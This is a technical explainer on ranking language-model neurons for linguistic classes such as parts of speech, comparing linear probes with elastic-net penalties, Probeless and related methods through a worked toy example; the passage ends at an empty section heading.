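# Ranking Neurons for Several Linguistic Classes at Once

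## The data, the classes and the kinds of ranking

Neuron analysis is a branch of interpretability research that studies what information is encoded in the individual dimensions, or neurons, of a neural network's internal representations. In language models, this usually means finding the neurons that distinguish linguistic classes, such as nouns from verbs or past tense from present. The result is a ranking of neurons by how closely each one is tied to a class. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) surveys the field and some uses of these rankings. One team found neurons in a translation system that had positive values for present-tense verbs and negative values for past-tense ones, and changed the output from present to past tense by altering those values. Others have used rankings to shrink models by removing neurons that matter little.

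Linguistic classes usually come in sets. A corpus annotated for parts of speech, for example, gives each word one of a few dozen tags. An analyst may want a ranking of neurons for each tag, one ranking for the whole set of tags, or both. Methods differ in which of these they can produce.

### Neurons, activations and labels

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers and computes a new list at every layer. In this literature, a neuron is one position in such a list. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues applies the word to a single output dimension of any component. In the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, a layer's output has 768 neurons and an attention head's output has 64. An activation is the value a neuron takes on one token, meaning one occurrence of a word in its context. The same word has different activations in different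 sentences, and its label can change too, so analysts label occurrences rather than dictionary entries. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, give the example of "make", which is singular in "I make" and plural in "They make".

All the methods start from a table X, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron, and a list y, with one label for each row. Each column of X holds one neuron's values over the whole corpus, and each row is the model's representation of one token. NeuroX, an open-source Python toolkit for neuron analysis, stores the data in this form.

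The labels come from human annotators or from software. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) used standard automatic taggers to label 20,000 sentences for training and 4,000 for testing, so its labels include any mistakes the taggers made. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) used about 40,000 tokens, covering 20 part-of-speech tags, from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of English.

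### A small example

A toy data set makes the calculations easier to follow. Suppose a corpus contains nouns, verbs and determiners (words such as "the") in equal numbers, and a model has four neurons. Within each class, every neuron's activations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 around these averages:

| Neuron | Noun | Verb | Determiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
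| n2 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| n3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| n4 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

Neuron n1 is high for nouns and near zero for everything else. Neuron n2 is highest for nouns, lower for verbs and lowest for determiners. Neuron n3 separates determiners from the other two classes but does not separate nouns from verbs, and n4 is high only for verbs.

Using n2 alone, one can classify about 97% of tokens correctly with a simple rule: values above 0.6 are nouns, values below −0.6 are determiners, and values in between are verbs. Each cut-off is two standard deviations from the class averages on either side of it, so the rule misclassifies about 2.3% of nouns, 2.3% of determiners and 4.6% of verbs. The verb rate is double because verbs can cross either cut-off. None of the other three neurons exceeds 67% accuracy by itself, because each has the same average for two of the classes.

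If the task is only to separate nouns from the rest, however, n1 does better than n2. A cut-off at 1.0 on n1 classifies more than 99.9% of tokens correctly, compared with about 98.5% for a cut-off at 0.6 on n2. So n1 should come first in a per-class ranking for nouns, while n2 is the strongest candidate for first place in an overall ranking, which orders neurons by their importance for all three classes together.

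### Concepts, property sets and overlapping labels

The simplest kind of label is a binary concept, which each token either has or lacks. Analysts can make such labels without an annotated corpus. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) describes a helper that marks tokens as positive or negative according to a word list, a text pattern or a short function. One example marks every token that ends in "ing", which includes "king" as well as "running".

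A property set is a group of classes, and each token belongs to exactly one of them. The term comes from the 2018 work of Dalvi and colleagues, who call a single label, such as *verb*, a property. Their classifier divides a probability of 1 among all the labels in the set, so evidence that a token is a noun lowers the probability that it is a verb. The meaning of a ranking for nouns therefore depends on the other classes in the set. In the toy data, n3 separates nouns from determiners well, with averages of 0.8 and −0.8, but it is useless for separating nouns from verbs.

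The same corpus can be labeled with several property sets. In the survey's example sentence, "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", the word "the" is a determiner under the part-of-speech scheme, a definite expression under a semantic scheme, and the first word of a noun phrase under a scheme that marks phrase boundaries. Switching between these schemes changes y but not the activations in X.

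Overlapping labels are harder to handle. The word "cats" is both a noun and a plural, but a list with one label per token can't record both. In machine learning, this is called a multi-label problem, as opposed to a multi-class one. The Penn Treebank avoids it with compound tags: NN for a singular noun, NNS for a plural one, and two more for proper names. The four tags are mutually exclusive, but the scheme then has no single class for nouns or for plurals, so a neuron may rank high for NNS because of either property.

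Torroba Hennigen and colleagues instead split each label into attributes with mutually exclusive values. They label "has" as person = third, number = singular, tense = present. Each attribute becomes a property set with its own label list and ranking, which keeps being plural separate from being a noun. This seems cleaner whenever the annotation allows it, but it takes more runs and will not by itself find a neuron that responds only to a particular combination, such as plural proper names.

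One-versus-rest turns a property set into binary concepts. With three classes it produces three problems (noun or not, verb or not, determiner or not), each with the same table X and a rewritten y. NeuroX has an option that does this by keeping one chosen tag and changing every other label to "OTHER". This loses information because "OTHER" mixes several classes. In the noun problem, n2 averages −0.6 over the "OTHER" tokens, which is halfway between verbs at 0 and determiners at −1.2 and typical of neither.

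### Preparing the data

Several decisions come before any ranking, and each can change which neurons end up on top.

The analyst first decides which layers supply the columns. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the 768 neurons of layers 2, 7 and 12 separately, to cover the beginning, middle and end of the model. The analyst can instead put all layers side by side. For BERT, the embedding layer and the twelve layers after it give 13 × 768 = 9,984 columns. Only this arrangement can show where in the model the top neurons lie, but it also ranks neurons from very different layers in one list.

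A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into units from the model's vocabulary, may split a word into several pieces. BERT's tokenizer splits "Mauritians" into "ma", "uri", "tian" and "s", while the one for GPT-2, an OpenAI model, produces "M", "aur", "it" and "ians". Each label applies to a whole word, so the analyst must reduce the pieces' activations to one row. NeuroX can use the first piece, the last piece or the average, and Antverg and Belinkov used the average. The choice matters most for a model such as GPT-2, which processes text from left to right. At the first piece of "Mauritians", it has not yet processed the plural ending, so an analysis of grammatical number that uses only the first piece would miss it.

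Studies also differ in which tokens they include. Antverg and Belinkov kept only words that have the attribute under study, so for gender they left out words such as "pizza". Fan and colleagues treated each tag as a concept and, for the methods that train a classifier, drew the negative examples at random from all the other words. This choice affects how a neuron scores. If the class is plural nouns, a neuron that responds to nouns in general will score well against words of every kind, because most of the negatives are not nouns, but it will score nothing if the negatives are all singular nouns.

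Rare classes provide few examples for ranking neurons. In the part-of-speech data of Fan and colleagues, the most common tag, singular noun, has 6,660 tokens and the rarest, plural proper name, has 204. They dropped any concept with fewer than 200 examples to keep training stable, and matched each remaining concept's examples with an equal number of negatives. For plural proper names, 70% of the combined data is used for training, so the classifier learns weights for 768 neurons from about 286 tokens, which is little data to base a ranking on.

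Balancing a whole property set discards even more data. By default, NeuroX's balancing function randomly cuts every class to the size of the smallest, which here would leave 20 × 204 = 4,080 tokens, a tenth of the data. Leaving the classes unequal keeps all the data but makes accuracy hard to interpret. For Latin, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that their probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy across attributes, and always guessing the most common value would have done about as well.

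The last step is to decide whether to rescale the neurons. Some neurons vary over a much wider range than others, and the differences between layers are especially large. If all of n4's activations in the toy data were multiplied by ten, its averages would become 0, 11 and 0 and its standard deviation would become 3, so it would identify verbs exactly as well as before. But a ranking by differences between averages would now put it far ahead of the other three neurons. A ranking by classifier weights could instead place n4 too low, because a tenth of the old weight would now have the same effect.

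The usual remedy is z-normalization. For each neuron one computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its activations over all tokens in the data, whatever their class, and replaces each activation z by

z′ = (z − μ) / σ

Every neuron then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the original and enlarged versions of n4 become identical.

Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, tested how normalizing activations changes which layers supply the top part-of-speech neurons. They trained a linear classifier on all layers of BERT and of XLNet, another language model, once with raw activations and once with normalized ones, and counted the top neurons from each layer. BERT's last layer supplied the fewest top neurons with raw activations, but was among the layers that supplied the most after normalization. XLNet's embedding layer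 went from supplying none to supplying more than any other layer.

The paper describes the experiment as preliminary, and a changed ranking isn't necessarily better. The paper also notes a possible drawback of normalizing. How much a neuron varies may indicate how important it is in the model, and dividing by σ removes that information. Normalization still looks like the safer default for comparing neurons across layers with a classifier. A study that reports where a model's part-of-speech neurons are without mentioning scale deserves some suspicion.

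### What "multi-class" covers

The 2023 toolkit paper by Dalvi and colleagues lists five methods and marks whether the toolkit's version of each "supports multi-class analysis". The linear probe is a classifier that scores each class by a weighted sum of activations. Probeless, which Antverg and Belinkov introduced, compares the classes' average activations without training anything. The Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues models each class as a multivariate normal distribution. IoU (intersection over union) measures how much the tokens that activate a neuron overlap with the tokens of one class. Mean Select, from Fan and colleagues, takes the difference between a neuron's average activation inside and outside a concept and divides it by the neuron's range.

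The first three columns below follow the toolkit paper. The last column gives the rankings as the NeuroX documentation describes them, except for Mean Select, which follows the definition by Fan and colleagues.

| Method | Trains a classifier | Marked as multi-class | Ranking it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes | Per class and overall |
| Probeless | No | Yes | Per class and overall |
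| Gaussian probe | Yes | Yes | Overall only |
| Mean Select | No | Yes | One concept at a time |
| IoU | No | No | One class at a time |

The "yes" in the third column conflates two abilities: learning from several classes at once, so that nouns, verbs and determiners all enter a single calculation, and returning a separate ranking for each class. The Gaussian probe has only the first ability. The toolkit fits it to the whole property set and returns one list, which doesn't show which class each neuron is associated with. Running IoU three times under one-versus-rest produces three per-class rankings, but each run uses only one class and its complement.

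The marks also describe the toolkit's code, which may differ from a method's published definition. Mean Select has a "yes", although Fan and colleagues define its score for a single concept against everything else. Anyone choosing a method from such a table should check which rankings the method returns as well as which labels it accepts.

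## Linear probes: one set of weights for each class

A linear probe can rank neurons for every class and for the whole property set after a single training run. Dalvi and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2018 as Linguistic Correlation Analysis, and Antverg and Belinkov call it LINEAR in their comparison of rankings. The method trains a classifier to predict each token's label from its activations, then uses the size of a neuron's weight to measure its importance. Turning weights into rankings only takes sorting and adding, but interpreting the weights takes more care because they depend partly on training choices unrelated to the language model.

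### The classifier and its loss

The probe has one weight for each combination of neuron and class, so one layer of BERT and a set of 20 tags need 768 × 20 = 15,360 weights. If z is a token's list of activations and θ_l is the list of weights for class l, the weighted sum that scores the class is θ_l · z. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(l | z) = exp(θ_l · z) / Σ_k exp(θ_k · z)

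The sum runs over all classes k. If a token scores 2 for noun, 1 for verb and 0 for determiner, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The published formula contains only these weighted sums. The code in NeuroX also adds a bias to each class's score, a constant that doesn't depend on the activations. For some classes, the bias accounts for most of the score.

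Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, summed over all tokens. The token above adds 0.41 to the loss if it is a noun, 1.41 if it is a verb and 2.41 if it is a determiner. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the total. If the token is a noun, it contributes to the step for each neuron's weights in proportion to the neuron's activation times 0.33 for the noun weight, −0.24 for the verb weight and −0.09 for the determiner weight. These factors are the ideal probability for each class (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) minus the predicted one.

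Each training token changes the weights of every class, and these changes add up to zero across the classes. A noun weight reflects how nouns differ from verbs and determiners together, and whichever class the probe currently confuses with nouns has more influence on it.

### What the two penalties do

Many different sets of weights can give nearly the same accuracy, especially when neurons are correlated. To narrow the choice, Dalvi and colleagues add two penalties to the loss:

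loss = −Σ_i log P(l_i | z_i) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

Here i runs over tokens, and the last two sums run over all the weights. The L1 penalty, or lasso, is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The L2 penalty, or ridge, is the sum of their squares. Using both penalties together is called the elastic net, and the analyst sets their strengths, λ₁ and λ₂.

The L1 penalty pushes small weights to zero because it pulls on a weight equally hard however small the weight is. The L2 penalty pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it makes weights smaller without removing them. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) gives the exact update for linear regression with standardized predictors: the L1 part subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each weight, stopping at zero, and the L2 part divides the result by a fixed factor. Suppose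 three uncorrelated neurons would have weights of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.05 without a penalty. Subtracting 0.1 gives 0.9, 0.2 and 0, whereas dividing the original weights by 1.1 gives about 0.91, 0.27 and 0.05.

The L1 and L2 penalties also treat correlated neurons differently. If two neurons have identical activations and a class needs a total weight of 2 on them, the L1 penalty is 2 whether the weights are (2, 0) or (1, 1), so it favours neither. The L2 penalty is 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so it favours equal weights. Friedman and colleagues make the general point that ridge (L2) gives each of k identical predictors 1/k of the weight it would get alone, while lasso (L1) tends to pick one and ignore the rest.

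They illustrate this with leukemia data from 72 samples, covering 3,571 genes. The lasso could use at most 72 genes, one for each sample, while ridge gave every gene a nonzero weight. The same limit can affect neuron analysis. With about 286 training tokens for plural proper names and 768 neurons, a pure lasso probe couldn't use much more than a third of the neurons, even if more of them carried the information.

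Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net because they expected networks to contain both focused neurons, which work alone, and groups of neurons that share information. The choice of penalty affects which neurons rank highest. Fan and colleagues compared lasso, ridge and elastic net as separate methods, training each as a two-class probe on the same part-of-speech data from BERT. Elastic net and lasso shared up to 64% of their top neurons, but ridge shared at most 29% with any other method. All three probes score classes with weighted sums, so the form of the classifier can't explain the disagreement.

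The lasso's arbitrary choice among near-duplicates also complicates claims about where information sits in a model. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained a single elastic-net probe on all layers of a model at once and counted how many top neurons came from each layer. In XLNet, most of the top part-of-speech neurons came from the lower layers, while in BERT they came from every layer. They argue that this gives sharper results than training one probe per layer, because probes on neighbouring layers often reach almost the same accuracy. But if neighbouring layers contain near-copies of a neuron, a strong L1 penalty may lead the probe to use only one of them, and the counts would then attribute to one layer information that several layers hold. An equally good probe might use different neurons and give different counts.

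Penalties also make the scale of activations more important. If a neuron's activations are ten times as large, a weight one tenth the size has the same effect on the probe's output, but the L1 penalty on that weight falls to a tenth and the L2 penalty to a hundredth. parsnip's *Multinomial regression via glmnet*, a documentation page for an R package, therefore tells users to put predictors on the same scale before fitting.

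### Choosing the penalty strengths

Dalvi and colleagues searched for penalty strengths on English part-of-speech tagging. They tried nine values from 0 to 1 for each of λ₁ and λ₂ (81 combinations). The table below shows the accuracy with only the L1 penalty, only the L2 penalty, and both at the same strength.

| Strength | L1 only | L2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.01% | 94.01% | 94.01% |
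| 0.00001 | 93.41% | 94.01% | 93.40% |
| 0.0001 | 90.87% | 93.99% | 90.85% |
| 0.001 | 82.80% | 93.71% | 82.71% |
| 0.01 | 47.73% | 91.28% | 46.06% |
| 0.1 | 14.30% | 80.51% | 14.30% |
| 1 | 14.30% | 14.30% | 14.30% |

The L1 penalty causes nearly all of the loss in accuracy until the L2 penalty becomes very strong. The repeated value of 14.30% suggests that the probe has stopped using the neurons and gives every token the same tag.

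They wanted to match the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties while still separating important neurons from unimportant ones. They set both penalty strengths to 0.00001, which lowered accuracy by 0.61 percentage points, and used the same values in all their other experiments.

This is a reasonable compromise, but accuracy measures the quality of a ranking only indirectly. The L2 penalty at 1e-5 leaves accuracy unchanged to two decimal places, but it may still have changed the order of the neurons. Strengths tuned for English parts of speech may also not suit French morphology or German.

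1e-5 doesn't transfer directly to other software either. The published loss sums over tokens, but NeuroX averages over each batch, which makes a given λ much stronger relative to the rest of the loss. The accuracies above probably come from an averaged loss too, since a strength of 0.001 would hardly matter against a sum over 20,000 sentences. The toolkit's L2 penalty is also the square root of the sum of squares. According to a comment in the code, this makes no difference because λ₂ rescales the penalty anyway, but that is true only if the analyst tunes λ₂ afresh instead of copying it. If the square root is 10 for the whole set of weights, the toolkit's penalty pushes each weight toward zero a twentieth as strongly as the squared penalty would at the same λ₂.

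NeuroX sets both penalty strengths to zero by default, so an analyst who doesn't change them trains a linear probe but not the elastic-net probe of Linguistic Correlation Analysis. Even with the penalties turned on, the toolkit's training tends to leave unneeded weights near zero instead of exactly at zero, so the order of the lowest-ranked neurons is mostly noise.

Durrani and colleagues, who include several of the 2018 authors, later described choosing the strengths by hand as "cumbersome and error-prone". They replaced it with a score for each pair of strengths:

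S = 0.5 (A_t − A_b) − 0.5 (A_z − A_l)

A_t is the trained probe's accuracy using only the top 20% of neurons, and A_b is its accuracy using only the bottom 20%. A_z is the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties, and A_l is the accuracy with the penalties being considered. The score increases with A_t − A_b, which is larger when the top and bottom neurons are clearly separated, and decreases with A_z − A_l, the accuracy lost to the penalties.

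With equal weights on the two differences, one point of separation offsets one point of lost accuracy. A probe with 90% accuracy for its top neurons, 20% for its bottom neurons and a loss of one point scores 34.5. A sparser probe with 92%, 15% and a loss of six points scores 35.5 and would be chosen instead, though whether it is the better choice depends on what the ranking is for. Choosing penalties by this score also favors those that make the top neurons do well when the others are set to zero, so the same masking procedure becomes a less independent test of the finished ranking.

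No choice of penalties helps if the probe has extracted little from the activations. Dalvi and colleagues compared their probes with a baseline that gives each known word its most frequent tag. For English parts of speech, the baseline reached 91.6% and the probe on a translation model reached 93.5%. They tested 12 combinations of model, language and task, and the probe did worse than the baseline in two, both in French. A probe that scores below the baseline may still have learned something, since it uses only activations while the baseline uses the identity of each word, but there is less reason to trust its weights.

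### From weights to a ranking for one class

To rank neurons for one class, the analyst sorts that class's weights by absolute value, largest first. The sign doesn't matter, because a neuron that is strongly negative for a class can identify it just as well as one that is strongly positive. Neuron 1902, one of the top verb neurons Dalvi and colleagues found, has a high positive activation on "Supports" and a high negative one on "misappropriated".

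Suppose a probe for the toy data has these absolute weights, chosen by hand so that each class's column adds up to 10:

| Neuron | Noun | Verb | Determiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| n2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| n3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| n4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The noun ranking starts with n1 and n2, the verb ranking with n4 and n3, and the determiner ranking with n2 and n3.

A full ranking contains every neuron, so the analyst also needs a cutoff for the important ones. The rule is to keep the top neurons that together make up a chosen share of the class's weight mass, which is the sum of its absolute weights. NeuroX goes down the sorted list until the running total reaches that share, and includes the neuron that reaches it. For nouns, n1 has 50% of the mass and n2 has 30%, so a share of 25% keeps only n1, and a share of 60% keeps both. Dalvi and colleagues used a share of 25% when they counted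 how many neurons each tag needs.

A cutoff set as a share of the total weight is sensitive to the many small weights at the bottom of the list. Suppose a class has one weight of 5 and 767 weights of 0.02. The small weights add up to 15.34, about three times the large one, so a 25% cut keeps 6 neurons and a 50% cut keeps 260. If an L1 penalty had set the small weights to zero, each cut would keep a single neuron. A long list of selected neurons can therefore mean that information about the class is spread out, or just that the penalty left many small weights nonzero.

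An alternative method in NeuroX avoids this problem by keeping every neuron whose absolute weight exceeds a chosen fraction of the class's largest weight. With a fraction of one half, it would keep one neuron in the example whether the other weights were 0.02 or zero. But the result depends heavily on a single weight, and the method can exclude a large group of neurons that each make a modest contribution.

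### One ranking for the whole property set

The overall ranking repeats the weight-mass cut at larger and larger shares:

1. Start with a small share, such as 1%.
2. For each class, find the top neurons that make up that share of the class's weight mass.
3. Combine these lists, and add any neuron that is not yet in the overall ranking to the end of it.
4. Raise the share and repeat until it reaches 100%.

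A neuron's place depends on the smallest share at which any class selects it. With the weights above, a run that uses shares of 25% and 60% goes as follows:

| Share | Noun | Verb | Determiner | Added to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | n1 | n4 | n2 | n1, n2, n4 |
| 60% | n1, n2 | n4 | n2, n3 | n3 |

The first three neurons enter together, and their order is arbitrary. Each is the top neuron of some class, and every class's list includes its top neuron at even the smallest share. In NeuroX, this happens at a share of 0%, where the toolkit starts. Smaller steps would show more precisely when n3 joins (at 51%, because n2 covers exactly half of the determiner mass), but they wouldn't separate the first three.

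These ties affect anyone who takes a fixed number of neurons from the list. With 20 tags, as many as 20 neurons can tie for first place, and the "top 10" would then arbitrarily leave out the best neuron for up to half of the tags. NeuroX returns the positions where each step ends, and cutting the list only at those positions avoids splitting a tie.

The ties also hide the difference between a neuron that helps with one class and a neuron that helps with several. In the toy data, n2 is by far the best single neuron for telling all three classes apart, but the algorithm ties it with n1 and n4 because each is the best neuron for some class. Adding up each neuron's weights over the three classes would be a simple way to break the ties, though it isn't part of the published algorithm. The sums are 9 for n2, 8 for n4, 7 for n1 and 6 for n3, which would put n2 first.

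Every class counts equally in the overall ranking, however rare it is. In Fan and colleagues' data, the top neuron for plural proper names, the rarest tag, would enter the ranking at the first step, along with the top neuron for singular nouns, the most common tag. Frequency affects the weights during training, since common classes contribute more to the loss, but it has no further effect on the selection because the algorithm compares each weight only with others in the same class. Even if a penalty halved all the weights of a rare class, each weight's share of the class total would stay the same.

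Treating classes equally is useful when the goal is to cover every tag, since a ranking weighted by frequency could consist almost entirely of neurons for nouns and punctuation. It is less useful when the goal is high accuracy with few neurons, because some of the top-ranked neurons are selected for classes that hardly affect accuracy. Rare classes also have the least reliable weights, and the algorithm gives those weights as much influence as well-estimated ones.

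### The same predictions from different weights

One problem with per-class rankings follows from the softmax formula alone. If we add the same number c to a neuron's weight for every class, every score rises by c × z, where z is the neuron's activation. Every exponential in the formula is then multiplied by exp(c × z). This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the probabilities don't change for any token.

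Only the differences between the classes' weights affect the predictions, so the cross-entropy loss can't determine the individual weights. Suppose the weights on neuron n1 are 2 for nouns, 0 for verbs and 0 for determiners. Subtracting t from all three changes the weights to (2 − t, −t, −t) but leaves the predictions unchanged. The penalties determine the value of t.

The L1 penalty on these weights is |2 − t| + 2|t|. It is lowest at t = 0, where it equals 2, so the weights stay at (2, 0, 0). The L2 penalty is (2 − t)² + 2t². It falls from 4 at t = 0 to a minimum of about 2.67 at t = 2/3, where the weights are (1.33, −0.67, −0.67). Friedman and colleagues proved that, in general, lasso shifts a neuron's weights so that their median is zero, ridge shifts them so that their mean is zero, and the elastic net uses a shift in between.

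The three probes predict the same labels but give different rankings for verbs. Suppose n1 has weights of (2, 0, 0), n4 has weights of (0, 2, 0), and the other neurons have none. Under L1, n4 has all the weight mass for verbs. Under L2, n4 has a verb weight of 1.33 and n1 has −0.67, so n1 accounts for a third of the mass. This makes n1, a noun neuron, look relevant to verbs, although its average is the same for verbs as for determiners.

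The L2 version is partly defensible because a high value of n1 is evidence against a token being a verb, which a negative verb weight reflects. But it is equally strong evidence against the token being a determiner, so it doesn't help distinguish verbs from determiners. A reader who sees n1 on the list for verbs will probably take it to mean something more specific.

Giving the two penalties equal strength, as in the 2018 experiments, doesn't remove the problem. If λ₁ = λ₂, the best shift for (2, 0, 0) is t = 0.5, which gives (1.5, −0.5, −0.5). Larger weights bring the result closer to ridge. For example, (20, 0, 0) becomes (13.5, −6.5, −6.5), while ridge alone would give about (13.3, −6.7, −6.7). Weights of (0.5, 0, 0) or smaller don't shift. So how far a noun neuron spills over into the other classes depends on the size of its weight.

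The effect of spillover also depends on the number of classes. Under ridge, a weight of 2 for one class out of 20 becomes 1.9, and each of the other 19 classes gets −0.1. Every neuron specific to one tag therefore adds a little to the weight mass of all the other tags. This lengthens the tail of small weights, so a weight-mass cut includes more neurons. With only two classes, ridge and elastic net turn weights of 2 and 0 into 1 and −1. The two classes then have identical rankings, so spillover is not a concern for a noun-or-not probe.

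Without a penalty, which is the default in NeuroX, the loss does not determine the shift, so the final weights depend on their random starting values and on the details of the optimizer. Two runs could make the same predictions and still produce different per-class rankings.

A simple check is to look at the differences between a neuron's weights for different classes. In the example, n1's noun weight exceeds its verb weight by 2 under either penalty, and its verb and determiner weights are equal. Subtracting each neuron's mean weight over all classes before ranking makes runs comparable, but it imposes the ridge convention and all of its spillover. Subtracting the median imposes the lasso convention, which keeps a noun neuron off the list for verbs.

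### The class in the middle

Another problem affects classes whose activations lie between those of other classes. It is also a derivation, and n2 in the toy data is enough to show it. Nouns average 1.2 on this neuron, verbs 0 and determiners −1.2, all with a standard deviation of 0.3. For normal distributions with equal spread and equally common classes, the ideal softmax probe has a weight of μ/σ² and a bias of −μ²/(2σ²) for each class, where μ is the class average and σ is the standard deviation:

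| Class | Weight on n2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 13.3 | −8 |
| Verb | 0 | 0 |
| Determiner | −13.3 | −8 |

The verb score is always 0, and the other two scores are both negative when n2 is between −0.6 and 0.6, so the probe has the same cut-offs as the simple rule for n2. It recognizes about 95% of verbs using n2 alone, but its verb weight on n2 is exactly zero, so a ranking for verbs would put n2 last.

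The mean and median of the three weights are both zero, so neither penalty would shift them. Used alone, n2 separates verbs from everything else with about 97% accuracy, about as well as n4. But n4 would rank first for verbs, with a weight of 12.2.

The bias is essential here. In the formula without biases, each class's score on a single neuron is a straight line through zero. The class with the largest weight therefore scores highest for every positive activation, the class with the smallest weight scores highest for every negative one, and classes with weights in between never score highest.

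A published fit shows the same pattern. *Multinomial classification (K classes)*, a documentation page for a Racket statistics library, fits a penalized softmax model to 12 points in three groups. The first of two predictors has values of 1 and 2 in one group, 3 and 4 in the middle group, and 5 and 6 in the last, so it could separate all three by itself. Its fitted weights are about −1.26 and 1.26 for the outer groups and exactly 0 for the middle one. The middle group's weight is all on the second predictor, where that group has high values.

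The lasso shifts each neuron's weights until their median is zero. With three classes, the median is the middle weight, so for every neuron, the class with that weight ends up with zero.

Real neurons can show this pattern. Dalvi and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a word is at the beginning, middle or end of its sentence. The top neuron's activation is strongly negative at the beginning, close to zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. By the same reasoning, a softmax probe would probably give that neuron a weight near zero for the middle class, even though its activation tracks position through the whole sentence. The overall ranking would still include the neuron because of its weights for the other two classes, but a ranking for the middle class alone might miss it.

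Training a separate probe for each class makes matters worse. The score of a verb-or-not linear probe on n2 either rises or falls steadily with the activation, so the probe can only label everything on one side of a single cut-off a verb. Verbs lie between the nouns and the determiners, so any cut-off that includes most verbs also includes one of the other two classes. Because the toy data are symmetric, the best fit has a weight of zero and gives every token a one-in-three chance of being a verb. It labels everything "not a verb" and is right 67% of the time. The softmax probe does use n2 to recognize verbs, even though the verb weights don't show it.

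Statisticians have long known a related effect called masking. ESL Notes' *Linear Regression of an Indicator Matrix*, a set of notes on a standard textbook, describes three classes that straight lines can separate perfectly. Fitting a separate linear regression for each class still never assigns a point to the class in the middle.

The effect is usually weaker with several neurons, because a class that is in the middle on one may stand out on another. *Decision Boundaries of Multinomial and One-vs-Rest Logistic Regression*, an example from the Python library scikit-learn, uses three classes in two dimensions. One class lies between the others horizontally but is centred somewhat above them. In an older release of the example, Dupre la Tour's *Plot multinomial and One-vs-Rest Logistic Regression*, the softmax model classified 99.5% of the training points correctly and the one-versus-rest model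 97.6%. Good accuracy for a one-versus-rest probe therefore doesn't rule out the problem for individual neurons, since the probe may have identified verbs from n4 and given n2 no weight.

Comparing classes in pairs helps here as well. On n2, the verb weight differs by 13.3 from both the noun weight and the determiner weight, which correctly marks n2 as separating verbs from each of the other classes. On n1, the verb weight differs from the noun weight but not from the determiner weight. One could score each neuron for a class by the smallest difference between that class's weight and any other class's weight. In the toy data, this puts n2 and n4 at the top for verbs and gives n1 and n3 a score of zero. No shift in the weights changes these scores.

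However, the rule is so strict that it gives no credit to n3, which separates verbs from determiners but not from nouns. With 20 tags, few neurons are likely to distinguish one tag from all 19 others, so averaging the differences may work better. Neither version is part of Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which ranks neurons by each class's own weights.

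## Rankings from class averages and class distributions

Ranking neurons by class averages involves fewer choices than ranking them by weights. There is no penalty to tune and no free shift between classes, so two analysts with the same activations and labels get the same list. But averages describe only the centre of each class. The Gaussian probe also uses the spread of each class and the correlations between neurons, which takes more computing and assumes that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution.

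### Probeless

The Probeless ranking of Antverg and Belinkov has three steps:

1. For each class, average every neuron's activations over the tokens of that class.
2. For each pair of classes, take the absolute difference between the two averages on every neuron.
3. Add up each neuron's differences over all pairs, and sort the neurons by the total, largest first.

If q(z) is the list of averages for class z, the list of scores is

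r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes. With only two classes, the score is just the distance between their averages. The toy data have three pairs:

| Neuron | Noun–verb | Noun–determiner | Verb–determiner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| n2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| n3 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| n4 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The overall ranking is n2, n1, n3, n4. Neuron n2 is the best single neuron for telling the three classes apart, so it belongs first, but it comes first partly by luck, because with three classes the total is always twice the distance between the highest and lowest averages, wherever the middle class lies. A neuron that averaged 1.2 for both nouns and verbs and −1.2 for determiners would also have a total of 4.8, although it couldn't separate nouns from verbs.

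With more classes, the total depends on how a neuron divides them. Suppose an analyst orders 20 tags by their averages on one neuron. The gap between two neighbouring tags counts once for every pair of tags on opposite sides of it, so a gap that separates one tag from the other 19 counts 19 times, while a gap that splits the tags ten and ten counts 100 times. A neuron that responds to a single tag therefore needs a gap more than five times as large to score the same as a neuron that splits the tags in half.

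The overall ranking from a linear probe has the opposite tendency, because it adds the top neuron of every class at the first step. Antverg and Belinkov considered this equal treatment a flaw. In their example, one label has ten important neurons and another has two. The original algorithm would fill the first ten places with five neurons for each label, ranking three unimportant neurons above five important ones. For their own linear ranking, they sorted neurons by average absolute weight over all classes, and found in early experiments that this worked better.

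### Two scores for a single class

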